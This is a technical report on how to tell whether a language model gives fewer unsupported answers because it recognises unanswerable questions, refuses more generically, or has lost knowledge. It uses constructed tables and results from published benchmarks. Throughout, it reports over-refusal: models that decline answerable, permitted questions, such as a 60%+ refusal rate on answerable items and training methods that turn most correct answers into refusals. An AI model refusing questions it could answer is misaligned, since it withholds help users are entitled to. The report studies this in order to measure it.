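# Separating refusal from loss of knowledge when a language model gives fewer unsupported answers

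## What can a fall in unsupported answers consist of?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give a fluent, definite answer when no correct one is available. A user who asks who wrote a nonexistent novel may well get a name. Researchers usually call such responses "hallucinations", but that word also covers mistakes about real things. This report uses the narrower term "unsupported answer" for a definite answer to a question that has no correct answer available, either because information is missing or because the question rests on a false premise.

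Developers can reduce unsupported answers by training the model further, putting a cautious instruction in its prompt, or steering it, which means adding a fixed vector to its internal activations while it runs. To test the change, they count unsupported answers from the model without it (the before model) and with it (the after model). If the count falls, the after model may have become better at spotting questions it cannot answer. It may also just decline more questions of all kinds, or have lost facts that the before model used to supply.

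In the extreme case, a model refuses every question, so it gives no unsupported answers but is useless. Some released models have come fairly close to this on particular tests. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on short factual questions from Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, refused 83.09% of them and answered 8.73% correctly, which leaves about 8% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 4.13% and answered 52.59% correctly, which leaves about 43% wrong. If we count only wrong answers, the small model looks about five times better. But when the models attempted an answer, they were wrong at similar rates, 48.37% for the small model and 45.15% for GPT-4o. The small model gave fewer wrong answers because it attempted only about a sixth of the questions.

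### Two sets of questions

To catch this, an evaluation needs a set of answerable questions and a set of unanswerable ones. A question is answerable if it has a known correct answer, either in a text supplied with it or in established fact, and unanswerable if no such answer is available. Bang and colleagues build the sets separately, using the Wikipedia questions as the answerable set and requests for information about invented animals, medicines, businesses and the like as the unanswerable set.

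Other researchers derive unanswerable questions from answerable ones to keep the two sets similar. If the sets differed in topic or style, a model might refuse one more often for reasons unrelated to answerability. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) took mathematics and science problems, deleted everything before the final question, and kept the intact originals for comparison. For *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) wrote 176 instructions for damaging a question or its accompanying passage. Their single-passage test starts only from questions that all the leading models under test had answered correctly, so the difficulty of the original is unlikely to explain a failure on the damaged version. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) match the questions most closely, changing only one phrase in each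 sentence. For example, "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" becomes the same question about *Starlight Reverie*, an invented title.

Some questions are hard to assign to one of the sets. Kirichenko and colleagues list six situations in which a model should abstain from giving a definite answer: the answer is unknown to anyone, the premise is false, the context lacks a needed detail, the user's intention is unclear, the question is subjective, or the facts have changed since the model's training. The last situation fits the definition above badly, because the question has a correct answer and the model only has an old one. An evaluator who counts such questions as unanswerable will credit a model for refusing them, even though a better-informed model could answer.

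Each response then falls under one of a few outcomes. The sample responses in this table are constructed, around the pair of novels.

| Question | Outcome | Sample response |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*? (answerable) | Correct answer | "Jane Austen." |
| | Wrong answer | "Charlotte Brontë." |
| | Refusal | "I'm not able to answer that." |
| Who wrote *Starlight Reverie*? (unanswerable) | Unsupported answer | "Helen Marsh, in 1987." |
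| | Informed abstention | "I know of no novel with that title, so I can't name an author. Is the title right?" |
| | Contentless refusal | "I'm not able to answer that." |

The same sentence appears twice in the table on purpose. A contentless refusal could be given in reply to any question, while an informed abstention states what is missing, unknown or false in the question asked.

The three outcomes on answerable questions are standard in the field, but on unanswerable questions most benchmarks record only whether the model abstained. Kirichenko and colleagues count a bare "I don't know" as abstention, along with a response that points out which part of the question has no answer. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, object to grouping these responses together. One of their examples asks how many metres James runs in a week if he runs three sprints three times a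 week, without giving the length of a sprint. A model that names the missing length tells the user what to supply. If the model only declines, the user cannot tell whether the question was defective or too hard for the model.

A model can also decline to answer when it should but often fail to give the right reason. On Muhamed and colleagues' single-passage test, GPT-4o missed 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it named the right kind of defect only 54.1% of the time. A benchmark that records only abstention would not detect this weakness, though it is also difficult to set rules for deciding which refusals are contentless.

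### Three changes that lower the same count

At best, an intervention replaces unsupported answers with informed abstention. The after model detects that it has no record of *Starlight Reverie*, or that the sprint has no length, and reports this. Its handling of answerable questions need not change.

Generic refusal is a tendency to decline whether or not the model could have answered correctly. It also lowers the number of unsupported answers, because some of the questions the model declines are unanswerable. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, point out that it is easy to produce, since an instruction to be more cautious raises the refusal rate without making the model any better at judging which questions to refuse. The drawback is that on answerable questions, correct answers turn into refusals along with wrong ones.

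Weaker recall is the least obvious of the changes. To answer a question with a false premise, a model needs something to build the answer from. If a user asks in which year Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize, a model that recalls a good deal about her career can offer a plausible year. A model that recalls little may give only a vague sentence or a refusal, which lowers the count of unsupported answers by one. But that model has also lost the knowledge it needs to give the best response, which is that Curie won only two. Weaker recall lowers the count only if the model responds vaguely or refuses instead of guessing. A model with fewer facts may simply guess, and in the results of Bang and colleagues, smaller models tend to be wrong more often than larger ones of the same family when they attempt an answer.

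These changes can also occur together. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), describes work in which training all of a model's parameters to abstain made the model refuse too often and forget general abilities. Training a small set of added parameters instead reduced both problems.

All three changes reduce the number of unsupported answers to unanswerable questions, so a lower count doesn't show which of them occurred. Sorting the responses that replaced those answers into informed abstentions and contentless refusals helps, but it isn't enough, because a model may recognize that a question is unanswerable and still give a contentless refusal. Results on answerable questions are also needed. If correct answers there hold steady while unsupported answers fall, neither generic refusal nor weaker recall is a likely explanation. If correct answers fall as well, at least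 one of the two is at work.

Published results show how important that second set is. GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused over 60% of the questions it should have answered. Those answerable questions had slight defects that a competent model should see through, so the figure probably overstates how often GPT-4o would refuse ordinary ones. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Its 17 models refused in 31% of responses to 270 coding requests that no program could satisfy as written. On solvable control requests, they wrongly refused once in 1,547 responses, and 95% of the responses were correct. The models refused too few of the impossible requests, but the control results make it very hard to attribute the refusals to a general habit of declining.

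A model can also give fewer unsupported answers about invented entities without giving fewer about real ones. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, the smaller of two new models abstained on invented entities more than three times as often as its predecessor. On short questions about real entities, both new models still attempted more than eight in ten, and hallucination did not improve. Because they attempted so many of these questions, blanket refusal cannot explain the progress on invented entities.

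### Refusal on policy grounds

A model may also decline a question it could answer, because its developers trained it not to help with requests of that kind. Wen and colleagues group the reasons for abstaining by whether they concern the query, which may be ambiguous or have no known answer, the model's own knowledge, which may be insufficient, or human values, such as safety and privacy. This report covers refusal for lack of an answer or of knowledge and excludes refusal because a request is disallowed.

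Refusals based on missing knowledge and refusals based on safety can be hard to tell apart in a transcript. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses matched requests built from shared templates, including one for asking how to find a certain person's phone number. A model could reply "I can't provide that" either because the person is invented and there is no number to find, or because the person is real and private and the model should not help find it.

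Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety overlap in a model's internal activations as well as in their wording. For each kind, Son and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between requests the model should refuse and near-identical ones it should answer. This gave them a knowledge direction and a safety direction, which they compared by cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones). In all six models, the similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where it was highest. Consistent with this, Itai and colleagues found that steering a model along the direction for one type of abstention also changed how often it abstained on the others. Both groups worked mainly with small models, of at most nine billion parameters, so the degree of overlap in the largest models is still unknown.

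An intervention aimed at safety refusals may also change how often a model refuses for lack of knowledge, and vice versa. When Son and colleagues trained models first to refuse unsafe requests and then to refuse what they did not know, safety refusals were frequent but correctness on knowledge questions dropped substantially. The reverse order preserved correctness. An evaluation of unsupported answers should therefore use only harmless questions, so that policy cannot explain a refusal. The term "over-refusal" can also confuse the two kinds of refusal. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) applies it both to OR-Bench, which tests whether models turn down benign requests, and to refusals of Wikipedia questions in *HalluLens*, though only the *HalluLens* refusals bear on lack of knowledge.

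### What it means for a model to know an answer

To determine whether a refusal hides a lost fact, an evaluator has to define what it means for a model to know a fact. Evaluators usually choose a deliberately minimal definition, as Pan and colleagues do when they define knowing as the ability to provide the correct answer. The evaluator must still decide how to word the question, how many tries to allow, what pass mark to set, and whether the model may reason at length before it answers.

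Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) define these conditions in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They put each question to a model eight times and compute a grade, *g* = *c* / (*c* + *i*), where *c* is the number of correct responses and *i* the number of incorrect ones. A model knows a fact if *g* exceeds 0.5 on all four questions about it. Two of these reverse the direction, for example by asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played its first gig. A model encodes a fact, a weaker condition, if *g* exceeds 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that first supply the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact. By these standards, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts tested, but without extended reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models encoded but did not directly know. Changing a setting can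 therefore change whether a model "knows" a fact, even though its parameters stay the same.

Refusals do not count toward *g*. A model that declined a question seven times out of eight and answered correctly once would score a perfect 1 on it. If it declined all eight times, the fact would drop out of the overall statistics. This hardly matters in Calderon and colleagues' data, where less than 5% of responses could not be marked right or wrong. But if the after model refused a third of its questions, leaving out refusals could decide the result.

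A more permissive definition also counts knowledge that doesn't appear in what the model writes. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) pair correct answers to a question with incorrect ones, and measure knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The score can come from the probabilities the model assigns to words, or from a simple classifier that reads its internal activations. Across three open models, measured knowledge was higher with the classifier than with any score based on probabilities, by 40% on average in relative terms. In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. Ranking a supplied answer is easier than producing it, and for a user, a fact the model never produces in 1,000 attempts is little different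 from one it lacks. Still, the result shows that failing to produce an answer, even over many attempts, is weak evidence that the model has lost the fact.

Under any of these definitions, a model can know a fact without stating it. If the before model named Jane Austen and the after model declines to answer, the refusal does not show whether the after model still knows the answer. An evaluator can learn more by requiring it to answer, which is called forced answering here. If it then answers "Jane Austen", the intervention changed whether the model gives the answer when it is free to decline. If it does not, the model failed to know the fact under the conditions tested, though a different wording or longer reasoning might still produce the answer.

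## How are lost correct answers traced question by question?

Before forcing any answers, an evaluator must identify which correct answers were lost. Totals can't show this, because a model may lose some correct answers and gain others. The evaluator therefore asks the before model and the after model the same answerable questions, keeps the wording, settings and grading rules fixed, and records both outcomes for each question. Each model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or refuse, so there are nine possible pairs of outcomes. Here is a constructed example with 1,000 answerable questions.

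| | After: correct | After: wrong | After: refused | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: correct | 480 | 20 | 200 | 700 |
| Before: wrong | 15 | 75 | 160 | 250 |
| Before: refused | 5 | 5 | 40 | 50 |
| Total after | 500 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |

Correct answers fall from 700 to 500. The before model's 700 consist of 480 that stay correct, 20 that become wrong and 200 that become refusals. The after model's 500 consist of the same 480, plus 15 answers that used to be wrong and 5 to questions the before model refused. When we subtract one total from the other, the 480 cancel:

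fall in correct answers = (correct → refused) + (correct → wrong) − (wrong → correct) − (refused → correct)

200 = 200 + 20 − 15 − 5

Here, the after model no longer gives 220 of the before model's correct answers, of which 200 became refusals and 20 became wrong. It also gives 20 new correct answers, which offset the 20 that became wrong, so the net fall of 200 equals the number that became refusals.

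*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses a similar identity for wrong answers. It assumes that the original model answers every question, so the number of wrong answers changes only when a wrong answer becomes correct, a correct answer becomes wrong, or a wrong answer becomes a refusal. For the constructed table, this gives 250 − (15 − 20) − 160 = 95 wrong answers, but the actual number is 100. The other five are questions that the before model refused and the after model answers wrongly. If the before model already refuses some questions, the table needs a row for them.

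### What the totals hide

Different changes can produce the same totals. Suppose that in the constructed example 80 correct answers became wrong instead of 20, and 75 wrong answers became correct instead of 15. The after model would still give 500 correct answers, 100 wrong ones and 400 refusals, but it would have stopped giving 280 of its old correct answers instead of 220.

A model's overall score can stay the same while the questions or tasks it gets right change. *After the Fix* (2026), which examines whether correcting an AI agent's stored experience helps it with other tasks, reports a test where the success rate stayed at 45% even though the agent succeeded at ten tasks it had previously failed and failed ten it had previously completed. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026), a model's accuracy levelled off after roughly 100 steps of reinforcement learning, but the number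 of questions it had once solved and now got wrong kept rising.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that gains in factual knowledge do not make up for losses, since knowing one US president does not compensate for forgetting another. They therefore count how many individual answers change from correct to incorrect, and the reverse, across almost 30 combinations of model and training. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, caused low to moderate forgetting overall, and more on questions about culture and general knowledge.

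Their method has only two outcomes, correct and incorrect, so it would group the 20 wrong answers in the constructed example with the 200 refusals. It can also record a loss when the model has only stopped presenting its answer properly. After further training on code, some models answered simple questions with text followed by code that often contained answers, which made the intended answer hard to extract.

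Multiple-choice questions add another problem, because a lucky guess can look like knowledge that the model later lost. Two models that guess at random between two options will show a "loss" on a quarter of questions, since the chance that the first is right and the second wrong is 0.5 × 0.5. Harmon and colleagues subtract the share of losses to expect from guessing alone. If a question has *k* options and the two models have accuracies *a* and *b*, that share is

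(1 − *a*) / (*k* − 1) × (1 − *b*)

The first factor estimates how often the before model was right by luck, and the second is how often the after model is wrong. With four options and a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, the correction is 2 percentage points. The formula assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer picks uniformly at random, and that its guesses before and after are independent. Questions that ask for a name or a date are much harder to guess correctly, but a model may still change its answer between two identical runs, and that variation has to be measured separately.

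*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) reports lost and corrected answers separately. One method it tests, EmbLoRA, lost 62 answers that had been correct and corrected 41 that had been wrong. A reader who saw only the net loss of 21 would underestimate how many correct answers were lost to the extra abstention. Another method, ReFrain, kept every correct answer, but its rate of correct abstention was 2.71 points lower than EmbLoRA's.

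### A split that needs only totals

Many papers publish no question-level results, but an evaluator can still roughly separate refusal from loss of knowledge using two figures that papers often report or that can be calculated from their totals. The attempt rate is the share of questions that receive a definite answer, and accuracy on attempts is the share of those answers that are correct. Multiplying the two gives the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.

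In the constructed example, the before model attempts 95% of the questions and is correct on 73.7% of its attempts, so it answers 70% of all questions correctly. The after model attempts only 60% of the questions but is correct on 83.3% of its attempts, so it answers 50% of all questions correctly.

How much of the 20-point fall comes from attempting less? The answer depends on the accuracy we use to value the missing attempts. At the before model's accuracy, they cost 25.8 points, and the rise in accuracy gives back 5.8. At the after model's accuracy, they cost 29.2 points, and the rise gives back 9.2. There is no strong reason to prefer either, so the usual compromise is to average the two periods' weights:

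effect of fewer attempts = change in attempt rate × average accuracy on attempts = −35 points × 78.5% = −27.5 points

effect of accuracy on attempts = change in accuracy × average attempt rate = +9.6 points × 77.5% = +7.5 points

The two effects add up exactly to the fall of 20 points. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the intervention improved the model's answers and so partly made up for the extra refusals. The question-level table shows why when its questions are grouped by which model attempted them. These figures are also constructed.

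| Who attempted the question | Questions | Before model correct | After model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 590 | 500 (84.7%) | 495 (83.9%) |
| Only the before model | 360 | 200 (55.6%) | none |
| Only the after model | 10 | none | 5 (50.0%) |
| Neither model | 40 | none | none |

On the 590 questions that both models attempted, accuracy fell slightly, from 84.7% to 83.9%. The apparent improvement comes from the 360 questions that only the before model attempted, of which it got just 55.6% right. Removing those questions raises the before model's accuracy on attempts from 73.7% to 84.7% without changing any of its answers. Changed answers on the remaining 590 then lower the figure by 0.8 points, and the after model's ten new attempts lower it by another 0.6, to the after model's 83.3%.

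The 7.5-point gain in accuracy on attempted questions still reflects a real improvement in which questions the model refuses. The after model refused 64% of the questions that the before model had got wrong, and 28.6% of those it had got right. If it had refused attempted questions at random, accuracy on attempts would have stayed about the same. Describing the gain as better answering overlooks the 200 dropped questions, out of 360, that the before model had answered correctly.

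The comparison on the 590 questions shows only the net change in correct answers, so it would look the same in the variant where 80 correct answers become wrong and 75 wrong ones become correct. The evaluator should report those two counts as well. The 590 questions are also the ones the after model answered, and they are easier than the rest, so stable accuracy on them does not show how the after model would do on the 360 it stopped answering.

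In practice, the refused questions can be almost as easy as the others. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer with the help of retrieved documents, includes Trust-Align 3B, a small model fine-tuned to abstain. It refused 395 answerable questions. The baseline model, without this fine-tuning, answered 43.2% of those correctly, compared with 49.1% of all answerable questions. Roughly 171 of the baseline's correct answers therefore became refusals. The reported percentages imply that there were about 700 answerable questions, and the total number of correct answers fell by about 185. The other 14 or so were a net loss on questions that Trust-Align still attempted. For the larger Trust-Align 7B, the same calculation gives about 210 correct answers that became refusals, out of a fall of about 234. Refusal therefore accounts for around nine tenths of the fall for both models.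 As in the constructed example, the fine-tuned models did not answer the remaining questions better.

### How researchers have used such tables

*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) presents an early nine-cell table and derives two scores from it. Over-conservativeness is the share of the before model's correct answers that become refusals, which is 200 out of 700, or 28.6%, in the constructed example. Among the questions that neither model answers correctly, prudence is the share that the after model refuses, which is 200 out of 280, or 71.4%, in the same example.

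Yang and colleagues defined no score for correct answers that become wrong. They attributed such changes to forgetting, which they wanted to separate from dishonesty, and relied on overall accuracy to detect it. But overall accuracy is a net figure, so gains on some questions can hide losses on others. After training with the method that scored best for honesty, Llama-2-Chat 13B refused 15.89% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA that it had previously answered correctly, a measure called over-conservativeness. Its accuracy before training was 73.71%, so nearly 12% of all questions must have gone from correct to refused. Yet accuracy fell by less than 5 points, to 68.88%.

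New correct answers may explain part of that gap, and a grading rule may explain some of the rest. If a reply contained both a phrase such as "I'm not able to" and the right answer, Yang and colleagues classed it as a refusal in the table but as correct when they calculated accuracy. For the flows to add up, an evaluator has to apply one rule to such replies throughout.

Later work often reduces the table to known and unknown questions. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, call a question known if the before model answers it correctly and unknown if it answers wrongly. On known questions, the after model can be correct, be wrong or refuse. On unknown questions, they allow only a wrong answer or a refusal. This separates correct answers that became wrong (20 in the constructed example) from those that became refusals (200). But it leaves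 out the 15 wrong answers that became correct and the 50 questions that the before model refused.

The missing row probably matters little in An and Xu's experiments, because they prompted the model before training with six examples of direct answers, which discourages refusal. The missing cell matters more. After training with their method, the accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct on Pararel, a set of questions about factual relations, rose from 48.8% to 59.4%. So at least 10.6% of the questions went from wrong to correct, even though under the partition they count as unknown and refusal counts as the right response. The training questions also came from Pararel, which may be why so many answers improved.

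Even so, the partition can expose a heavy loss of correct answers. An and Xu score answering and abstaining separately, each with an F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and is high only if both are. For abstaining, precision is the share of refusals that fall on unknown questions, and recall is the share of unknown questions that the model refuses. They also tested R-Tuning, an earlier method that trains a model to say "I don't know" to training questions it had answered wrongly. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with R-Tuning scored 84.5 for abstaining but only 25.1 for answering. The abstaining score barely reflected the drop in overall accuracy from 27.6% to 4.5%, a net loss of about five sixths of the model's correct answers.

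Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, build the loss into a single score, which they call Hallucination F1. Its precision is simply accuracy on attempts. Its recall is the number of correct answers the after model gives, divided by that number plus the correct answers of the before model that have become refusals. In the constructed example, precision is 83.3%, recall is 500 / (500 + 200) = 71.4%, and the F1 score is 76.9%. The formula simplifies to

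F1 = 2*C* / (2*C* + *X* + *L*)

where *C* is the number of correct answers after the intervention, *X* the number of wrong answers, and *L* the number of correct answers that became refusals. *X* and *L* have the same weight. If the 20 correct answers that became wrong in the constructed example had become refusals instead, the score would not change at all. It is therefore useful for comparing interventions on the same before model, but it cannot separate refusal from wrong answers as causes of a loss.

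Altinisik and colleagues used it to compare two ways of training a model to refuse. Knowledge probing trains the model to refuse questions it previously got wrong. Their own method, VeriFY, trains it to draft an answer, write a related checking question, answer the original question again, and refuse if its two answers disagree. The results below are for Google's open model Gemma-2-9B on HotpotQA, whose questions were not used in training. The VeriFY column is for the version that trains the model to produce everything in the training examples except the incorrect answers.

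| Share of questions (%), unless noted | Before | Knowledge probing | VeriFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37.0 | 15.7 | 30.2 |
| Wrong | 46.7 | 8.5 | 23.7 |
| Refused | 16.3 | 75.8 | 46.1 |
| Correct answers that became refusals | – | 21.2 | 7.2 |
| Accuracy on attempts (%) | 44.2 | 64.9 | 56.0 |
| Hallucination F1 | – | 51.3 | 66.1 |

Knowledge probing looks best on accuracy, but on the questions that the trained model still attempted, it was correct almost exactly as often as the before model. The before model answered 37.0% of all questions correctly. The trained model refused some of these, amounting to 21.2% of all questions, and attempted the rest, amounting to 15.8%. It answered 15.7% of all questions correctly. Its accuracy on attempts therefore rose by more than 20 points because it stopped attempting the other questions. The split by attempt rate attributes +11.2 points to this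 rise and −32.5 to fewer attempts.

With VeriFY, the equivalent figures are 29.8% before and 30.2% after, so its answers hardly improved either. But it lost fewer correct answers per error avoided than knowledge probing did. VeriFY reduced wrong answers by 23.0 points while turning correct answers into refusals on 7.2% of questions, compared with 38.2 points and 21.2% for knowledge probing.

Hallucination F1 also depends on how often the model refused questions before training. Altinisik and colleagues count only its correct answers from that stage as known, so they treat every question it refused as one it could not have answered. This matters little for a model that almost never refuses, but Llama-3.2-3B refused 43.5% of the HotpotQA questions before any of this training. If it knew some of those answers, later refusals of those questions would not count as losses.

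A test of general knowledge cannot replace forced answering. Gemma-2-9B scored 71.87% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, before knowledge probing and 71.57% after it. The training evidently did not destroy the model's general knowledge, but MMLU does not test the HotpotQA answers that became refusals.

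## Does the model still know what it now refuses to say?

Forced answering, which puts the refused questions to the model again without letting it decline, takes five steps:

1. Run the after model normally on the answerable questions and collect the ones it refuses.
2. Change the prompt for those questions. Delete any sentence that permits the model to decline, add an instruction to give its best answer, and leave the rest alone.
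3. Ask each question again in a new conversation, so that the earlier refusal is not in the model's context.
4. Score the new answers by the same rule as before. Count any remaining refusals separately instead of marking them wrong.
5. Do the same with the questions that the before model refused.

Pan and colleagues calculate a score called the Refusal Index using a second run meant to force an answer. The prompts for the two runs both contain worked examples, and differ only in how strongly they encourage refusal and how many of the examples end in a refusal. The paper reports that most models rarely refuse when told always to answer.

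In the constructed example, the after model refused 400 of the 1,000 answerable questions and got 190 of those right when forced to answer. The before model refused 50 and got 10 of those right when forced.

| Correct answers (constructed) | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given when free to refuse | 700 | 500 | 200 |
| Added by forced answering | 10 | 190 | −180 |
| Total | 710 | 690 | 20 |

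The fall shrinks from 20 points to 2. The other 18 points are withheld answers, meaning correct answers that the after model refuses to give but produces when it has to answer. It withholds 190 of them, 180 more than the before model. The remaining 2 points may be a real loss or variation between runs. An evaluator who skipped the last step would compare 690 with 700 and report a fall of 1 point.

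These totals are also net figures, so gains on some questions can hide losses on others. Of the after model's 400 refusals, 200 were on questions that the before model had answered correctly. Forced answering produced only 190 correct answers in total, so the after model failed to answer at least 10 of those 200 correctly. In the normal run, it also gave wrong answers to another 20 questions that the before model had answered correctly. At least 30 of the earlier correct answers were therefore lost, even though the total fell by only 20. To find out which ones, the evaluator has to add the forced answers to the question-level table.

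### Forced answers from a search agent

Forcing a model to answer the questions it refused also shows how well it chose what to refuse. In the constructed example, the after model gets 47.5% of its refused questions right when forced to answer, compared with 83.3% of those it attempted. The refused questions were harder, but the model could still answer almost half of them correctly.

Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, found a much wider gap. They trained a system in which a searcher collects passages from Wikipedia and a generator answers from them or replies "unknown". Training rewarded the generator for a correct answer when the passages were sufficient and for replying "unknown" when they were not. To force an answer, they removed the sentence that told the generator to reply "unknown" when it could not find an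 answer.

With the open model Qwen3-8B, the generator was right on 53.84% of the questions it chose to answer and 10.94% of those it had declined, averaged over seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 47.72% and 12.89%. Random refusal would have made the two rates about equal. Few refusals withheld a correct answer, so generic refusal can explain very little of the generator's behaviour. Park and colleagues conclude that the generator declines because it is uncertain whether the evidence is sufficient.

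The results support this conclusion, though the forced-answer accuracy is probably a little low because an answer counted as correct only if it matched a reference answer exactly. Correct answers that were worded differently were marked wrong. Across all questions, with refusal disabled, the Qwen3-8B system scored 47.2% by exact matching and 57.4% when another language model judged its answers. That difference of about 10 points is too small to close the gap between 11% and 54%.

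However, the comparison doesn't include the generator from before it was trained to refuse. It shows that the generator mostly refused questions it would have got wrong, but not whether it would have done better on those questions without that training.

Another experiment by Park and colleagues suggests that this kind of training can reduce a model's ability to answer. In the full version, they added irrelevant passages to some of the sufficient evidence so that the generator practised answering from difficult evidence. Without those passages, the generator refused more often during training when it should have answered, and its average accuracy was 2.6 points lower at test time, when refusal was disabled. Park and colleagues argue that a generator biased towards refusing may never learn to answer from difficult evidence. But removing the passages also directly reduced practice with such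 evidence, so it is unclear how much of the 2.6 points is due to refusal. In either case, a test that forces the model to answer would show a real shortfall even though the model had not forgotten anything.

### When the refusal habit outlasts the forced prompt

Forced answering is valid only if the instruction to answer stops the model from refusing. Sometimes a change to the prompt stops refusals completely. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions and half did not. When every test prompt omitted this instruction, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero, so deleting one sentence is enough to force an answer from a model like this.

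Other models answer when they have to, but less accurately than they could. The best evidence for this comes from unlearning, where researchers try to remove chosen facts from a trained model, for example after someone asks for their personal data to be deleted. Those researchers want the knowledge to be gone, while an evaluator here hopes it is still there, but both face the same measurement problem because a model that merely refuses can look like one that has forgotten.

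Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, included two controls that could not have removed any knowledge, because they left the model's parameters unchanged. The model had learned the profiles of fictitious people. In one control, an added instruction told it to reply "I don't know". In the other, a steering vector pushed it towards the same reply. They then gave each version the same 120 questions with four options each, and took the option letter with the highest probability as its answer, so it could not refuse.

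| Version of the model | Correct when free to refuse (%) | Refused (%) | Correct under forced choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.67 | 0 | 64.17 |
| Told to refuse | 0 | 100 | 43.33 |
| Steered to refuse | 0 | 92.5 | 45.83 |

Random picks would score 25%, so the forced choice revealed knowledge that the refusals had hidden completely, but not all of it. Both controls had exactly the same parameters as the original model, so they had lost no knowledge, yet they scored 18 to 21 points lower. Presumably the instruction or the vector still disturbed the choice between options. An evaluator who relied on the forced scores alone would wrongly conclude that the model had lost nearly a third of its correct answers.

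If the intervention under test is a prompt or a steering vector, the evaluator can avoid this mistake by switching the intervention off, which restores the original model with all its knowledge. Forced answering can still measure how much the model can produce while the intervention is on, but a shortfall is not evidence about what the model's parameters contain.

Training can't be switched off in this way, but the controls used by Chen and colleagues suggest a check. An evaluator can instruct the model from before training to refuse, then force it to answer and count how many of its originally correct answers don't return. Since this model has lost no knowledge, the count gives a rough idea of how many known answers forcing fails to recover. The estimate will be imperfect because a trained habit of refusing may be stronger or weaker than a prompted one.

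Further training is another way to check whether a model is withholding answers it knows. Park and colleagues trained their Qwen3-8B system for roughly 100 more steps, rewarding only correct answers and giving nothing for "unknown". Average accuracy rose by just 0.7 points. The model had therefore been withholding very few correct answers out of caution, and even that small gain may partly reflect extra practice at answering.

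Small amounts of leftover caution matter most when the remaining difference is small. In the constructed example, the two totals differ by 20 questions. If the after model still declined or carelessly answered 20 questions whose answers it knew, that alone would produce the difference.

### When a guess looks like knowledge

Forcing a model to answer also lets it guess correctly by luck, especially in multiple choice, though that format is a convenient way to prevent refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that models almost never refused multiple-choice versions of questions they had mostly refused in open form, and that they answered them about as accurately as questions they never refused.

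A simple correction for chance assumes that a model knows a share *p* of the answers and picks at random among *k* options on the rest. Its accuracy is then

*a* = *p* + (1 − *p*) / *k*

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*ka* − 1) / (*k* − 1)

Corrected for guessing, the original model's 64.17% accuracy on four-option questions in Chen and colleagues' test corresponds to knowing 52.2% of the answers. The corrected figure is 24.4% for the version told to refuse and 27.8% for the steered version, so the forced choice recovered only about half of the knowledge the original model showed.

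The correction estimates how many answers a model knows, but not which ones. This is a problem for scores that combine refusals and forced answers question by question, because one forced choice is too little evidence to decide whether a particular refusal was justified. Chen and colleagues calculate an "honest refusal" score, the share of questions that the model both refuses and gets wrong under forced choice. The version told to refuse scored 56.67%. Their own unlearning method, which trains the model both to lose the facts and to admit not having them, scored 58.33%. The scores are nearly equal even though forced accuracy was 43.33% for the version told to refuse and 15.83% for the unlearned model. The first refused every question, so all its forced errors counted in its favour, while the unlearned model gave the exact refusal phrase on only 70% of questions.

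Asking each question several times, with the options in a different order each time, gives better evidence. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, counts a question as known only if the model answers correctly in every rotation of the options. With four options, a model that guesses independently each time will pass on 1 question in 256, and a model that always picks the option labelled A will never pass. However, the rule also excludes questions whose answers the model knows but gives unreliably.

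Accuracy well below chance can also suggest that a model retains knowledge, because it must be able to tell the correct option from the others to avoid it consistently. Chen and colleagues checked for this because their unlearned model scored 15.83%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Across the 120 questions, the model ranked the correct option first 19 times, second 36, third 36 and last 29, which is fairly even. When they rotated the options, its average accuracy was 27.71%. These results gave little sign that the model still distinguished the correct answers.

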